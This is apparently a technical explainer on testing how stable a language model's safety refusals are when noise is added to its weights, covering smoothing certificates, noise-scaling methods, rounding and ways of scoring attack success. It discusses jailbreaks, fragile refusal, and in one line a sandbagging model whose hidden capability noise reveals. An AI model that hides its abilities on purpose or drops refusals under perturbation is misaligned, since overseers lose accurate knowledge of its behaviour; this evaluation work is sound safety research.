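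Raising σ extends the guarantee in proportion, provided that the model still scores well under the larger noise. This is one reason Chen and colleagues propose training models with noise. For ordinary words, though, the model is unlikely to work under the amount of noise required. With p = 0.9, certifying a substitution between tokens a distance of 1 apart would take a σ of about 0.78. Each embedding in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so this noise would add a random vector of length about 47 to every token's embedding.

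In general, the guarantee can cover a substitution only if the noise makes the two tokens hard to tell apart. At the distance where a score of 0.9 could fall to 0.5, someone guessing from one noisy embedding which of the two tokens it came from would be right about 74 per cent of the time. A model that confuses tokens this often may treat a harmless substitution as harmless, but it would also struggle to distinguish "bomb" from "cake", which it must do to refuse the right requests.

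### An average of noised models is not the deployed model

The formula applies to the average score of many noised copies, but users normally talk to one model without noise. The original work on images has the same gap. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, explains that randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one and certifies the replacement.

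Chen and colleagues try to narrow the gap with a second theorem, which covers a single noised copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's score falls below the average by no more than:

Lσ√(2 log(1/δ))

Here L is the steepest rate at which the unsmoothed score can change as the weights change. Nobody knows L for a large language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient of a neural network can't be bounded, which is why they smooth the score. If a tester marks each answer only as a refusal or not, L is infinite, because the score jumps.

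Even a modest L would make the second theorem useless here. If L were 133, the steepest slope the smoothed score can have at σ = 0.003, the formula would subtract about 0.98 for 95 per cent confidence from a score that can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues also observe that a single draw gives results comparable to many draws. This is useful evidence about typical behaviour, but a guarantee would still need a value for L.

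A developer could make the first theorem apply by adding new noise before every answer. The guarantee would then cover the system's average behaviour, but users can send the same request repeatedly. If noised copies refuse a particular request 90 per cent of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

Another obstacle is the number of samples needed, because p has to be known for the prompt in question. The average over a set of AdvBench requests can be 0.9 even if p is much lower for some of them. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.9 for one request takes 44 draws if every draw leads to a refusal, and more if any does not. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which adds noise to images, gives the usual requirement as tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input and calls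 this impractical for large models. With weight noise, a tester can at least try many prompts on the same noised copy of the model.

### Fragile weights do not imply a successful prompt

Chen and colleagues also argue the converse, that if some change to the embedding matrix makes the model fail, some change to the input must also make it fail. They say this would help explain why attackers who have a model's weights can jailbreak it so easily.

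The algebra gives a δx for any change to W, because the columns of the embedding matrix span the embedding space and can be combined to produce any vector the weight change could add. But that combination might be 0.3 of one token minus 0.2 of another, plus small amounts of thousands more. A user can send only whole tokens, and there may be no sequence of them with nearly the same effect. The combination also depends on x, so one weight change that removes refusal for every request may correspond to a different δx for each request.

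Most weights are outside the embedding matrix, which holds about 7 per cent of them in Qwen2.5-7B. The rest are in later layers and the output matrix, and changing them can have effects that no change to the embeddings would reproduce. For instance, five prompt attacks recovered little of the unlearned knowledge from Che and colleagues' models, but brief fine-tuning recovered much more. If some prompt always succeeded whenever a model's weights were fragile, at least one of those attacks should have recovered much more too, unless all five missed a prompt that would have worked.

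### Evidence from image classifiers

Although the guarantee is weak, the idea behind it may still be partly right. To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their weights, a method called sharpness-aware minimisation, and then attacked the classifiers' inputs. In one comparison, a classifier with standard training got 3.4 per cent of the attacked inputs right, and one trained against weight changes got 25.4 per cent. The second classifier also got slightly more clean inputs right, 78.7 per cent compared with 76.0.

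Training directly against altered inputs worked much better, raising accuracy under attack to between 52.4 and 57.5 per cent, depending on the method, though accuracy on clean inputs fell to between 58.3 and 64.2 per cent. So resistance to weight changes gave some resistance to altered inputs, but less than half as much as direct training did.

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason in a simplified model, a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Let η be the strength of each weak feature, and let ε_AT and ε_SAM be the sizes of the input and weight changes used in training. The two methods give the same reliance on the reliable feature when:

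2 + 3/ε_SAM² ≈ 2η/ε_AT

With η = 0.1, training against input changes of 0.01 has the same effect as training against weight changes of about 0.41. The exact ratio wouldn't apply to a language model, but it shows why weight noise that looks large may correspond to a small change in the input.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) note that the simple equivalence between weight and input changes leaves out the nonlinear structure of networks with many layers. They account for that structure and prove that if a model's error stays flat as the weights of its penultimate layer change, the model also resists small changes to its inputs, but only near the inputs used to measure flatness.

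Their formula for sharpness, the opposite of flatness, shows how a model can be flat and wrong. For one input, it is:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

Here w is the layer's weights, φ is the list of numbers the layer receives, and ŷⱼ is the probability the model gives to answer j. The formula does not include the correct answer. With two possible answers, the middle term is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99 per cent sure, whether or not it is right. In the paper's experiments, attacks on images tended to move them from sharp regions into flat ones, where the model was confidently wrong.

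Walter and colleagues worked only with images, where an attacker can make changes as small as they like. If language models behave the same way, some successful jailbreaks may be as stable under weight noise as refusal is, though not all, because Peng and colleagues found jailbreak prompts that stopped working on noised copies. Walter and colleagues' result still gives testers a reason not to assume that a model with stable refusals on one set of requests will refuse differently worded ones.

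### Randomising the words instead

A tester who wants a guarantee about changed words can put the randomness in the words and avoid the conversion to weights. *CluCERT* (2025) does this for models that sort text into categories. It makes many copies of a sentence, masks some words at random, replaces them with words of similar meaning, and returns the category that the model chooses most often:

g(w) = the category c with the highest probability that f(T(w)) = c

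Here w is the original sentence, T(w) is a randomly altered copy and f is the original classifier. The random changes are the same kind as those the tester wants to guard against, so the size of the guarantee doesn't depend on distances between embeddings. The guarantee still covers the smoothed system g, not f, so anyone relying on it would have to run the altered copies and take the vote each time they use the system.

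## How to add the noise

Noise of 0.1 in one paper can be the same as noise of 0.002 in another, because researchers measure it in different units. Anyone who wants to repeat a test or compare it with another needs to know how the testers scaled the noise, which weights they added it to, whether they added it directly or through an adapter, and what numerical precision they used.

### One scale for every weight, or one for each layer

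The simplest method is to add noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight. Tice and colleagues did this, raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and found that models became incoherent above 0.01.

The alternative is to make the noise proportional to the weights it disturbs. Peng and colleagues draw a random direction d and rescale the part of it that falls in each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

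Here θᵢ is the list of weights in layer i, and the double bars mean the length of a list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing by ‖dᵢ‖ scales the random part to length 1, and multiplying by ‖θᵢ‖ makes it as long as θᵢ. The noised model is θ + αd̂, so α = 0.1 adds noise a tenth as long as the weights in every layer.

To convert α into a standard deviation for each weight, multiply it by the typical size of the layer's weights:

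σᵢ = α · ‖θᵢ‖ / √nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of weights in the layer, and ‖θᵢ‖/√nᵢ is their root mean square (RMS). If the weights average zero, the RMS equals their standard deviation, so α = 0.1 gives σ = 0.002 in a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02.

Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps and stopped there because the models were "completely broken" outside that range. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, α = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.01, the level above which Tice and colleagues saw incoherence. The match is only rough because the size of the weights varies between layers.

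The main argument for scaling the noise is that weights differ in size between layers. Noise of σ = 0.002 is 20 per cent of a typical weight in a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 4 per cent where the standard deviation is 0.05. Unscaled noise therefore disrupts layers with small weights the most, relative to what they normally compute. *FLARE* (2026), which adds noise to normalising flows (models of probability distributions), scales it separately for each block of weights for this reason.

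Li and colleagues also scaled the noise because noise of a fixed size can do different damage to two networks with identical outputs. The same is true of language models. Most use attention, in which a query matrix Q and a key matrix K together determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and multiplying Q by 10 while dividing K by 10 changes no output. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of rescaling to three language models to check that it does not affect the paper's measure of similarity between models. The rescaling does change the effect of unscaled noise. If noise on Q and noise on K originally contributed equally to the error in the attention scores, the same σ now produces an error about seven times as large, because a Q ten times larger multiplies the noise on K. Noise scaled to each matrix has the same effect before and after the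 rescaling.

Researchers have used several scaling rules, which give different results for the same setting:

| What the noise scales with | Standard deviation of the noise on one weight | At a setting of 0.1, in a layer with standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The setting itself | 0.1 |
| The layer's length | Setting × RMS of the layer | 0.002 |
| The matrix's standard deviation | Setting × standard deviation | 0.002 |
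| The average absolute weight | Setting × that average | About 0.0016 |
| Each weight's own size | Setting × that weight's absolute value | 0.002 for a weight of 0.02, and zero for a weight of zero |

*Spectral Signatures* scales the noise to the standard deviation of the weights, and *FLARE* scales it to their average absolute value. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses multiplicative noise, which scales the noise on each weight to that weight's size, as Murray and Edwards did in the 1990s. In a large layer, multiplicative noise has almost the same total length as noise scaled to the length of the layer's weight vector, but more of it falls on the largest weights.

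The rules based on length and on standard deviation give different amounts of noise when the weights don't average zero. One example is a language model's normalisation gains, which rescale the activations between layers and are often close to 1. If a set of gains has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a setting of 0.1 adds noise of 0.1 under the length rule and 0.005 under the standard deviation rule.

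Readers can't convert every published noise scale. *Aligned but Fragile* describes its weight noise as absolute and reports levels from σ = 1 to σ = 3. Noise with an actual σ of 1 would be 50 times the size of a typical weight (0.02) and would destroy the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reported σ = 1 raised perplexity only from 8.3 to 10.4, so the levels must be multiples of some smaller unit. Neither the text nor the appendix gives that unit, so anyone repeating the test would need to find it in the code. One guess is 0.001, which would bring the levels close to those of Gan and Isola (0.001) and Chen and colleagues (0.003).

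The unit of σ may also vary within the paper. In one comparison, a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct has a perplexity of 22.5 at σ = 2. In another, versions of the same model with ten more training steps have a perplexity of about 12.4 at σ = 2, although those steps left its perplexity without noise unchanged at 7.6. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the standard deviation of the noise, the RMS of the weights, and the noised model's perplexity.

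### The same draw at every level, or a new one

A tester can raise the noise level by scaling up one set of random numbers or by drawing a new set at each level. Peng and colleagues scaled a fixed direction, and *Spectral Signatures* also reuses one set of random numbers at every level. Tice and colleagues drew a new set for each noise level σ.

If a tester scales the same random draw to each noise level, any difference between two levels comes from the size of the noise. If the draw changes, a jump between neighbouring levels may come from the new direction instead. However, a single draw changes the weights in only one direction, which may be unusual. In *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small amount of noise sometimes lowered the model's score, while a larger amount of the same noise raised it. A tester can get the benefits of both methods by choosing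 several seeds, scaling each seed's draw to every level, and comparing the seeds at each level.

### Which weights to disturb

Testers can add noise to all the weights, only the linear layers, or one layer at a time. Linear layers are the matrices that multiply hidden states, and they hold most of a language model's weights. Restricting noise to them leaves the embeddings and normalisation gains unchanged. A model has few gains, but each one rescales the same position in every hidden state, so noise on them can do disproportionate damage.

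The choice of which weights to disturb can be confounded with the choice of how to add the noise. Tice and colleagues disturbed all the weights when they added noise directly, but only the linear layers when they used adapters. If the two methods give different results, the reason may be which weights received noise.

Disturbing one layer at a time shows which parts of the model a behaviour depends on. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* does this to link types of error to stages of processing. It favours noise over setting activations to zero because a tester can raise noise gradually and trace a smooth curve, whereas zeroing tends to make the model fail outright.

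*Aligned but Fragile* turns the idea into a sensitivity score for each layer ℓ:

S_noise(ℓ) = f(θ₁, …, θ_ℓ + ρv_ℓ, …, θ_L) − f(θ₁, …, θ_L)

Here f is the model's loss on a set of safety examples. The loss rises as the model gets worse at producing the wanted answers. The noise v_ℓ has a standard deviation of 1, ρ sets its scale, and all other layers keep their original weights. The full score also includes a multiple of the rise in loss from quantising only that layer.

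In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the full score selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. Two scores from pruning research, which estimate how much a model needs each weight, selected layers 13 to 16 and layers 28 to 31. The layers that most weaken safety when disturbed are evidently not always the ones a pruning score ranks highest.

The paper then trained only the selected layers to make refusal more stable. After 4-bit quantisation, the attack success rate was 9.0 per cent with layers chosen using the sensitivity score, compared with 11.3 and 13.7 per cent with layers chosen using the two pruning scores. Under weight noise at σ = 2, all three selections gave 10.7 per cent, so the sensitivity score had no advantage there, although noise is half of what it measures.

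The formula uses the same ρ for every layer, so a layer may score highly just because its weights are small. One draw per layer may also be too few to rank layers whose scores are close. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights and averaging over several draws would deal with both problems.

### Adding noise directly

Direct addition needs little extra memory. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, train models by scoring many noised copies and moving the weights towards the copies that did best. They worked with σ = 0.001 and 0.0015 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and their procedure suits testing too:

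1. Store the seed of each draw.
2. Go through the model layer by layer, generating the noise for one layer and adding it to the weights in place.
3. Put the questions to the noised model.
4. Reset the random-number generator to the same seed, generate the same noise again and subtract it.

The tester needs only enough extra memory to hold the noise for one layer. The seed recreates the noise only if the tester goes through the layers in the same order. Even then, a different software version or type of chip may produce different numbers from the same seed.

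### Adding noise through low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + c·BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, such as 8, and c is a fixed scaling factor. Developers normally use adapters to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, but a tester can fill them with random numbers instead. Both matrices need noise, because fine-tuning usually starts with one of them at zero, and the product BA is zero if either matrix is.

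To match direct noise of scale σ_direct, Tice and colleagues give the numbers in A and B this standard deviation:

σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) · √σ_direct

With r = 8 and σ_direct = 0.0052, this is 1.68 × 0.072, or about 0.12.

The formula depends on c. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, each multiplying a number from B by a number from A. One such product has variance σ_LoRA⁴, so the sum has variance r·σ_LoRA⁴. Taking the square root and including c gives the noise on each weight:

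σ_direct = c · √r · σ_LoRA²

With c = 1/r, this rearranges to the formula above. Tice and colleagues derive their version from a scaling postulate that introduces a factor of r². Multiplying BA by 1/r has the same effect, because it divides the variance by r².

With c = 1, the exponent changes sign and σ_LoRA = r^(−1/4)·√σ_direct, which is about 0.043 in the example. A tester who used 0.12 with c = 1 would add noise of about 0.042 to each weight, which is eight times the intended amount and twice the size of a typical weight (0.02). Adapter software often sets c itself, so it is worth measuring the standard deviation of c·BA for one layer before running the test.

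Low-rank noise differs from independent noise even when the variances match. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-8 noise comes from only 65,536 random numbers. At rank 1, each entry is one number from B times one from A, so a large number in B enlarges the noise across a whole row. Low-rank noise also has more extreme values. At rank 1, about 0.6 per cent of entries lie more than four standard deviations from zero, roughly a hundred times the share for Gaussian noise.

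*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that low-rank noise approaches Gaussian noise as the rank rises. It scales the noise by c = 1/√r, which keeps the variance the same at every rank. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyses the same noise and points out that, at low rank, the possible draws have zero volume in the space of matrices. Unlike independent Gaussian noise, low-rank noise is not equally likely to point in every direction.

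Low-rank noise is useful despite these differences because it is faster to run. Many noised models can share the same W and differ only in their thin matrices, so one computer can run them as a batch. Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the unmodified model in batches. A tester who needs hundreds of draws may prefer many low-rank ones to a few independent ones, after checking on a small sample that both kinds of noise give similar results.

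### Rounding

Many open-weight models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only certain values. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 it is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. If a tester adds noise to a weight near 0.02 and stores the result in bfloat16, the weight changes only if the noise is larger than half that gap. At σ = 0.0001, about 46 per cent of such weights stay unchanged.

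| Weight near | Gap in bfloat16 | Unchanged at σ = 0.0001 | Unchanged at σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00003 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.00024 | 78% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 0.0078 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

Rounding doesn't necessarily make the noise smaller overall. At σ = 0.0001, only some weights near 0.02 change, but each of those moves by at least a full gap between representable values. The standard deviation of the changes across all weights near 0.02, including those that stay the same, is still about 0.0001. At lower settings, the noise soon disappears. At σ = 0.00002, only about 0.2 per cent of weights near 0.02 would change, and a tester who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the model had tolerated the noise.

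Adding the noise in 32-bit arithmetic avoids the rounding problem only if the model also runs with 32-bit weights, because converting them back to bfloat16 rounds them again. The unmodified model should then run in 32 bits too, so that the comparison measures the effect of the noise and not of the change in format. An adapter avoids this rounding as long as the software keeps its update BA separate from the original weights W.

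Rounding also affects the step in Qiu and colleagues' procedure that restores the original weights. Suppose a weight of 0.0001 receives noise of 0.003. The gaps between bfloat16 values are wider near the sum than near the original weight, so the stored sum can be wrong by up to 0.000008. That error remains after the tester subtracts the noise, and can be as much as 8 per cent of the original weight. Such errors can build up over hundreds of draws. Periodically reloading the original weights removes them, and repeating the test without noise at the end shows whether they mattered.

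### The effect on one layer

Suppose a linear layer receives a hidden state x, and every weight has independent noise of scale σ. Each output shifts by the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its own random number. This shift is Gaussian, with standard deviation:

σ‖x‖

If x contains 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, its length is 64, and noise with σ = 0.002 shifts each output by about 0.13. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and are unrelated to x, the outputs have a typical size of 0.02 × 64, or 1.28. The shift is then 10 per cent of the output, just as the noise is 10 per cent of the weights. Training aligns the weights with some inputs, which then produce larger outputs, so the same noise shifts those outputs by a smaller percentage.

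Independent noise on a layer with 4,096 outputs shifts the output for a given input by a total amount that varies by only about 1 per cent between draws. The shift from low-rank noise varies more, because the noise first reduces the input x to the r numbers in Ax, and the shift is small whenever those numbers are small. At rank 1, the shift is less than a tenth of the typical amount in about 8 per cent of draws and more than twice the typical amount in about 5 per cent. Low-rank tests therefore need more draws for the same reliability.

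Weight noise stays fixed for the whole draw, whereas testers usually redraw activation noise at every step. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), which studies models that pass their input through the same block repeatedly, adds activation noise like this:

v + ρ · RMS(v) · z

Here v is the hidden state of one token, z is a list of Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation 1, and ρ is the noise level. The noise is proportional to the current state, and every injection uses a new z. *Aligned but Fragile* also scales its activation noise, using the standard deviation of the activations.

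A relative noise level of 0.1 can shift a layer's output by about 10 per cent whether it is applied to the weights or the activations, but the effects on a long answer can differ. If a layer receives nearly the same hidden state at 100 tokens, weight noise shifts its output in nearly the same way each time. Fresh activation noise shifts it in 100 unrelated ways, so the average shift is only about a tenth as large. Qiu and colleagues similarly contrast weight noise, which is drawn once for the whole response, with random token choice, which adds new noise at every token.

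### The expected rise in loss

For small noise, calculus gives an estimate of the average damage to the whole model. Let f(θ) be the loss, g the list of its slopes (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes) and H the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Then:

f(θ + ε) ≈ f(θ) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

The noise is as likely to go up a slope as down it, so the middle term averages zero. In the last term, the random numbers for two different weights are independent and their product also averages zero. Only the diagonal of the table remains, which gives:

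E[f(θ + ε)] − f(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H)

E is the average over draws. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of H's diagonal entries, each of which measures how sharply the loss curves along one weight. *Aligned but Fragile* defines fragility as the left-hand side, and Kaya and Hashemi derive the same σ²/2 term for the slope of the averaged score.

The formula predicts that doubling σ quadruples the rise in loss. Perplexity figures from *Aligned but Fragile* allow a check, since the loss on ordinary text is the natural logarithm of perplexity and the check works in any unit of σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

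| σ (unit not stated) | Perplexity | Rise in loss | Rise divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.28 | – | – |
| 1 | 10.43 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 1.5 | 13.89 | 0.517 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 20.75 | 0.918 | 0.230 |

The fit is very close, even at a noise level that more than doubles perplexity. The same check supports the suspicion about the Qwen2 figures. In the comparison where perplexity is 22.5 at σ = 2, the ratio in the last column stays at 0.27. In the comparison where perplexity is 12.4 at that level, the ratio is 0.06 at σ = 1, 0.12 at σ = 2 and 0.09 at σ = 3, so those noise levels probably don't share a consistent scale.

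Testers can't assume such a good fit in advance. Kaya and Hashemi note that the accuracy of their expansion depends on the number of weights and higher derivatives as well as σ. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of scores, the method can treat the score as a straight line only if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. For eight billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.00001, far below the noise levels in most tests.

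The formula also requires a smooth quantity, so it doesn't apply to a count of refusals. At the three noise levels in the table, the attack success rate measured by a trained classifier rose by 4, 5 and 6 percentage points, although the rise in loss quadrupled. A tester can therefore use perplexity to measure how strong the noise is, but not as a substitute for measuring refusal directly.

Because the trace is a sum over weights, each layer contributes separately to the average rise in loss. Its contribution is half its noise variance times the trace of its part of the Hessian, so scaling the noise to each layer changes how much that layer contributes. If a tester disturbs each layer separately and averages over enough draws, the rises in loss should sum to the rise from disturbing all the layers together. A large gap would mean that the noise is too strong for the formula.

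When the noise is small, low-rank noise raises the expected loss by the same amount as independent noise of the same variance, because its entries are uncorrelated even though they aren't independent. Matching the variance isn't enough when comparing the best or worst of many draws, or a behaviour that fails abruptly, because the shape of the noise can also matter.

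## How to score a noised model

A noised model may stop refusing harmful requests because it now answers them, or because it can no longer write a sentence. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these cases, so at each noise level a tester needs to record the model's refusal rate, its performance on harmless questions and its perplexity, and then read some of its answers.

Perplexity depends on the text the model predicts, so the tester should name that text. *Aligned but Fragile* uses WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Peng and colleagues use 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Predicting someone else's writing well is only indirect evidence that the model itself still writes well.

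An ability score rarely falls to zero, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct averaged 68 per cent over the 11 tasks in *Aligned but Fragile*. After quantisation so harsh that its perplexity reached 3,232, it still averaged 31 per cent, which is probably little more than it would get by guessing.

The scoring method also affects the shape of the curve. Some tests compare the probabilities the model gives to a set of possible answers, and their scores decline smoothly as noise grows. Others score the model's written answers as right or wrong, and their scores tend to stay level and then collapse. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason they found basins for general ability when Peng and colleagues had found a gradual decline. A tester who scores refusal from written answers and ability from probabilities may mistake a difference in scoring for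 a difference between the behaviours.

### Nonsense that counts as compliance

The simplest way to score refusal is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and count every answer without one as a successful attack. But a model that outputs only nonsense after noise is added no longer produces these phrases, so it scores as fully compliant.

*Aligned but Fragile* scored the same harmful requests in three ways. The HarmBench classifier is a language model trained to judge whether an answer is a clear instance of the harmful behaviour requested. Llama Guard 3 is a language model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. The keyword method checks for the opening phrases of a refusal. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they gave these attack success rates:

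| Condition | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 (unit not stated) | 10.0 | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.1 | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 3,232 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |

In the last row, the keyword method counts a wrecked model as answering every harmful request, while the HarmBench classifier labels none of its answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 flags nearly three quarters of them, so using a classifier doesn't by itself solve the problem. Nonsense is unlike most of the text these classifiers are trained on, so testers have reason to check the labels they give it.

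The same disagreement appears under weight noise. Between no noise and σ = 2, the keyword rate rises by 6.6 percentage points and the HarmBench rate falls by 4.8. The keyword rate minus the HarmBench rate is roughly the share of answers that neither refuse nor help, and it grows from about 4 to 15 per cent. The model refused less often, but more of what it wrote instead was useless, so the lower HarmBench rate doesn't mean that refusal recovered.

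Peng and colleagues scored refusal by keywords, so their safety basin might have been only the region where the model could still write. They checked this on LLaMA2-7B-chat and found that perplexity stayed low along a random direction unless the noise exceeded 0.4 of each layer's length. At −0.25, the model correctly added up a start-up's spending over two years, and it responded to a harmful request by beginning a fluent tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced only fragments.

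This is good evidence that refusal can fail while the model still writes well, though it comes from one direction in one model. The samples also show why a tester should read the answers to harmless questions. At +0.25 the model still refused to write the virus tutorial, but it called the spending question unclear and didn't solve it.

Peng and colleagues also repeated the test with Llama Guard 2 and found a similar basin. That agreement is more convincing below 0.4, where the text was fluent, than above it, given how Llama Guard 2's successor scored the wrecked Qwen2 model.

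### Other text that counts as a refusal

Keyword scoring can also make the opposite error and count a response as a refusal when it isn't one. When Peng and colleagues gave the base version of LLaMA2-7B harmful requests in the chat model's format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt, which the keyword search counted as a refusal. As a result, the measured attack success rate was below 100 per cent, even though the base model has had no safety training.

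Some common refusal phrases also appear in LLaMA2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid "unethical" content and mentions questions that are "not factually coherent". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) includes a list of 37 refusal phrases that follows the one published with AdvBench. Among them are "unethical", "is not" and "never". A long harmful answer that contains "never" would also count as a refusal under this list.

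Keyword matching misses refusals that contain none of the listed phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared keyword matching with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The keywords missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language, and matched the human labels on 77.5 per cent of the answers. A classifier trained to recognise refusals matched the labels on 90 per cent.

The scorer's error rate may change with the noise level, in which case a tester can't trust the shape of the curve. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) found that a keyword search missed between 7 and 30.5 per cent of refusals, depending on how the model had been trained, and missed most where the measured refusal rate was lowest. Part of the apparent difference between models therefore came from the scoring. Noise could have a similar effect, because Chen and colleagues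 observed that noised models often reword their answers without changing the substance. A tester should hand-label some answers at several noise levels, since a scorer that works on the unchanged model may fail on the noised ones.

### Choosing a classifier

Wan and colleagues applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 answers, which two models had given to jailbreak prompts. One annotator labelled 48 of the answers as successful attacks. Five of the scorers compared with those labels as follows, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect:

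| Scorer | κ | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering yes or no under written rules | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| Keywords | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |

Llama Guard 3 tends to count too many successes and the HarmBench classifier too few. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap* also got lower rates from the HarmBench classifier than from Llama Guard 3 in every comparison. An annotator read 56 answers that Llama Guard 3 had flagged and judged only 39 to be harmful answers to the request. Running both classifiers gives a rough range for the true rate, at least while the model still writes coherently.

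The choice of classifier can reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. By the human labels, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were about equally vulnerable (4.2 and 5.0 per cent). The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters judged coherence as well as harm, and found only 4 of 67 flagged answers incoherent. The paper tests defences against jailbreaks, and none of these answers came from a noised model. A heavily noised model would produce far more nonsense.

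Answers from a noised model are better sorted into three categories than two: refusals, harmful answers, and answers that are neither. The third category includes fluent text as well as fragments. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave this attack a success rate of 96 per cent, while a language model following a detailed rubric gave it 2.7 per cent. One model translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 answers.

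Testers need a rule for scoring faulty instructions, because a noised model may try to explain how to build a weapon and get the chemistry wrong. For the most serious requests, Wan and colleagues counted such attempts as successes even if the steps would not work, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. A tester checking whether the noised model still refuses should count every real attempt to comply. The quality of the answer also matters if the tester wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

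### What a single summary score hides

Peng and colleagues reduce the whole curve to one number, called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and S < S_max

Here S(α) is the attack success rate at noise level α, and S_max is its highest possible value, 100. A model that refused every request at every noise level would score 100.

Averaging the refusal rate over the whole noise range mixes the depth of the safety basin (how often the model refuses) with its width (how much noise its refusals withstand). A model that refuses every request up to α = 0.25 and none beyond it scores 50, as does one that refuses half of all requests at every noise level. Only the first is safe under light noise, and neither is safe under heavier noise.

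The condition S < S_max makes the score ambiguous. Taken literally, it excludes every point where the attack success rate is 100, so the model with the narrow basin would score 100 even if its basin were a tenth as wide. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE both as the average margin of all the sampled models and as an average depth within the basin, which are different quantities.

Their scores suggest that they applied the condition. LLaMA2-7B-chat lost its fluency beyond α = 0.4, a region that covers a fifth of the range. If keyword scoring gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent there, the average VISAGE score over the whole range could not exceed 80, but they report 85.3. Anyone who calculates VISAGE should say which version they used and report the basin's width separately, for example as the highest noise level at which the attack success rate stays under 10 per cent.

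Small differences in VISAGE scores mean little. Peng and colleagues give Vicuna-7B-v1.5 a score of 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another, and this 4.1-point difference is larger than the difference between some of the models they rank. They also propose using VISAGE to predict damage from fine-tuning, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

*Aligned but Fragile* instead measures a robustness gap, the expected rise in loss on safety examples when noise is added to the weights, E[f(θ + ε)] − f(θ). A gap of zero means that noise doesn't change the loss on average, so a model that was never safe can also have a gap of zero.

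The starting attack success rate should always be reported with the change, because the change alone can make a model that gives more harmful answers look sturdier. In the paper, at a noise level that brought both models to a perplexity of 13.9, the HarmBench rate rose by 5.0 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by about half a point for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. But the noised copies of Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 30.2 per cent of requests, compared with 15.7 per cent for those of Llama-3.

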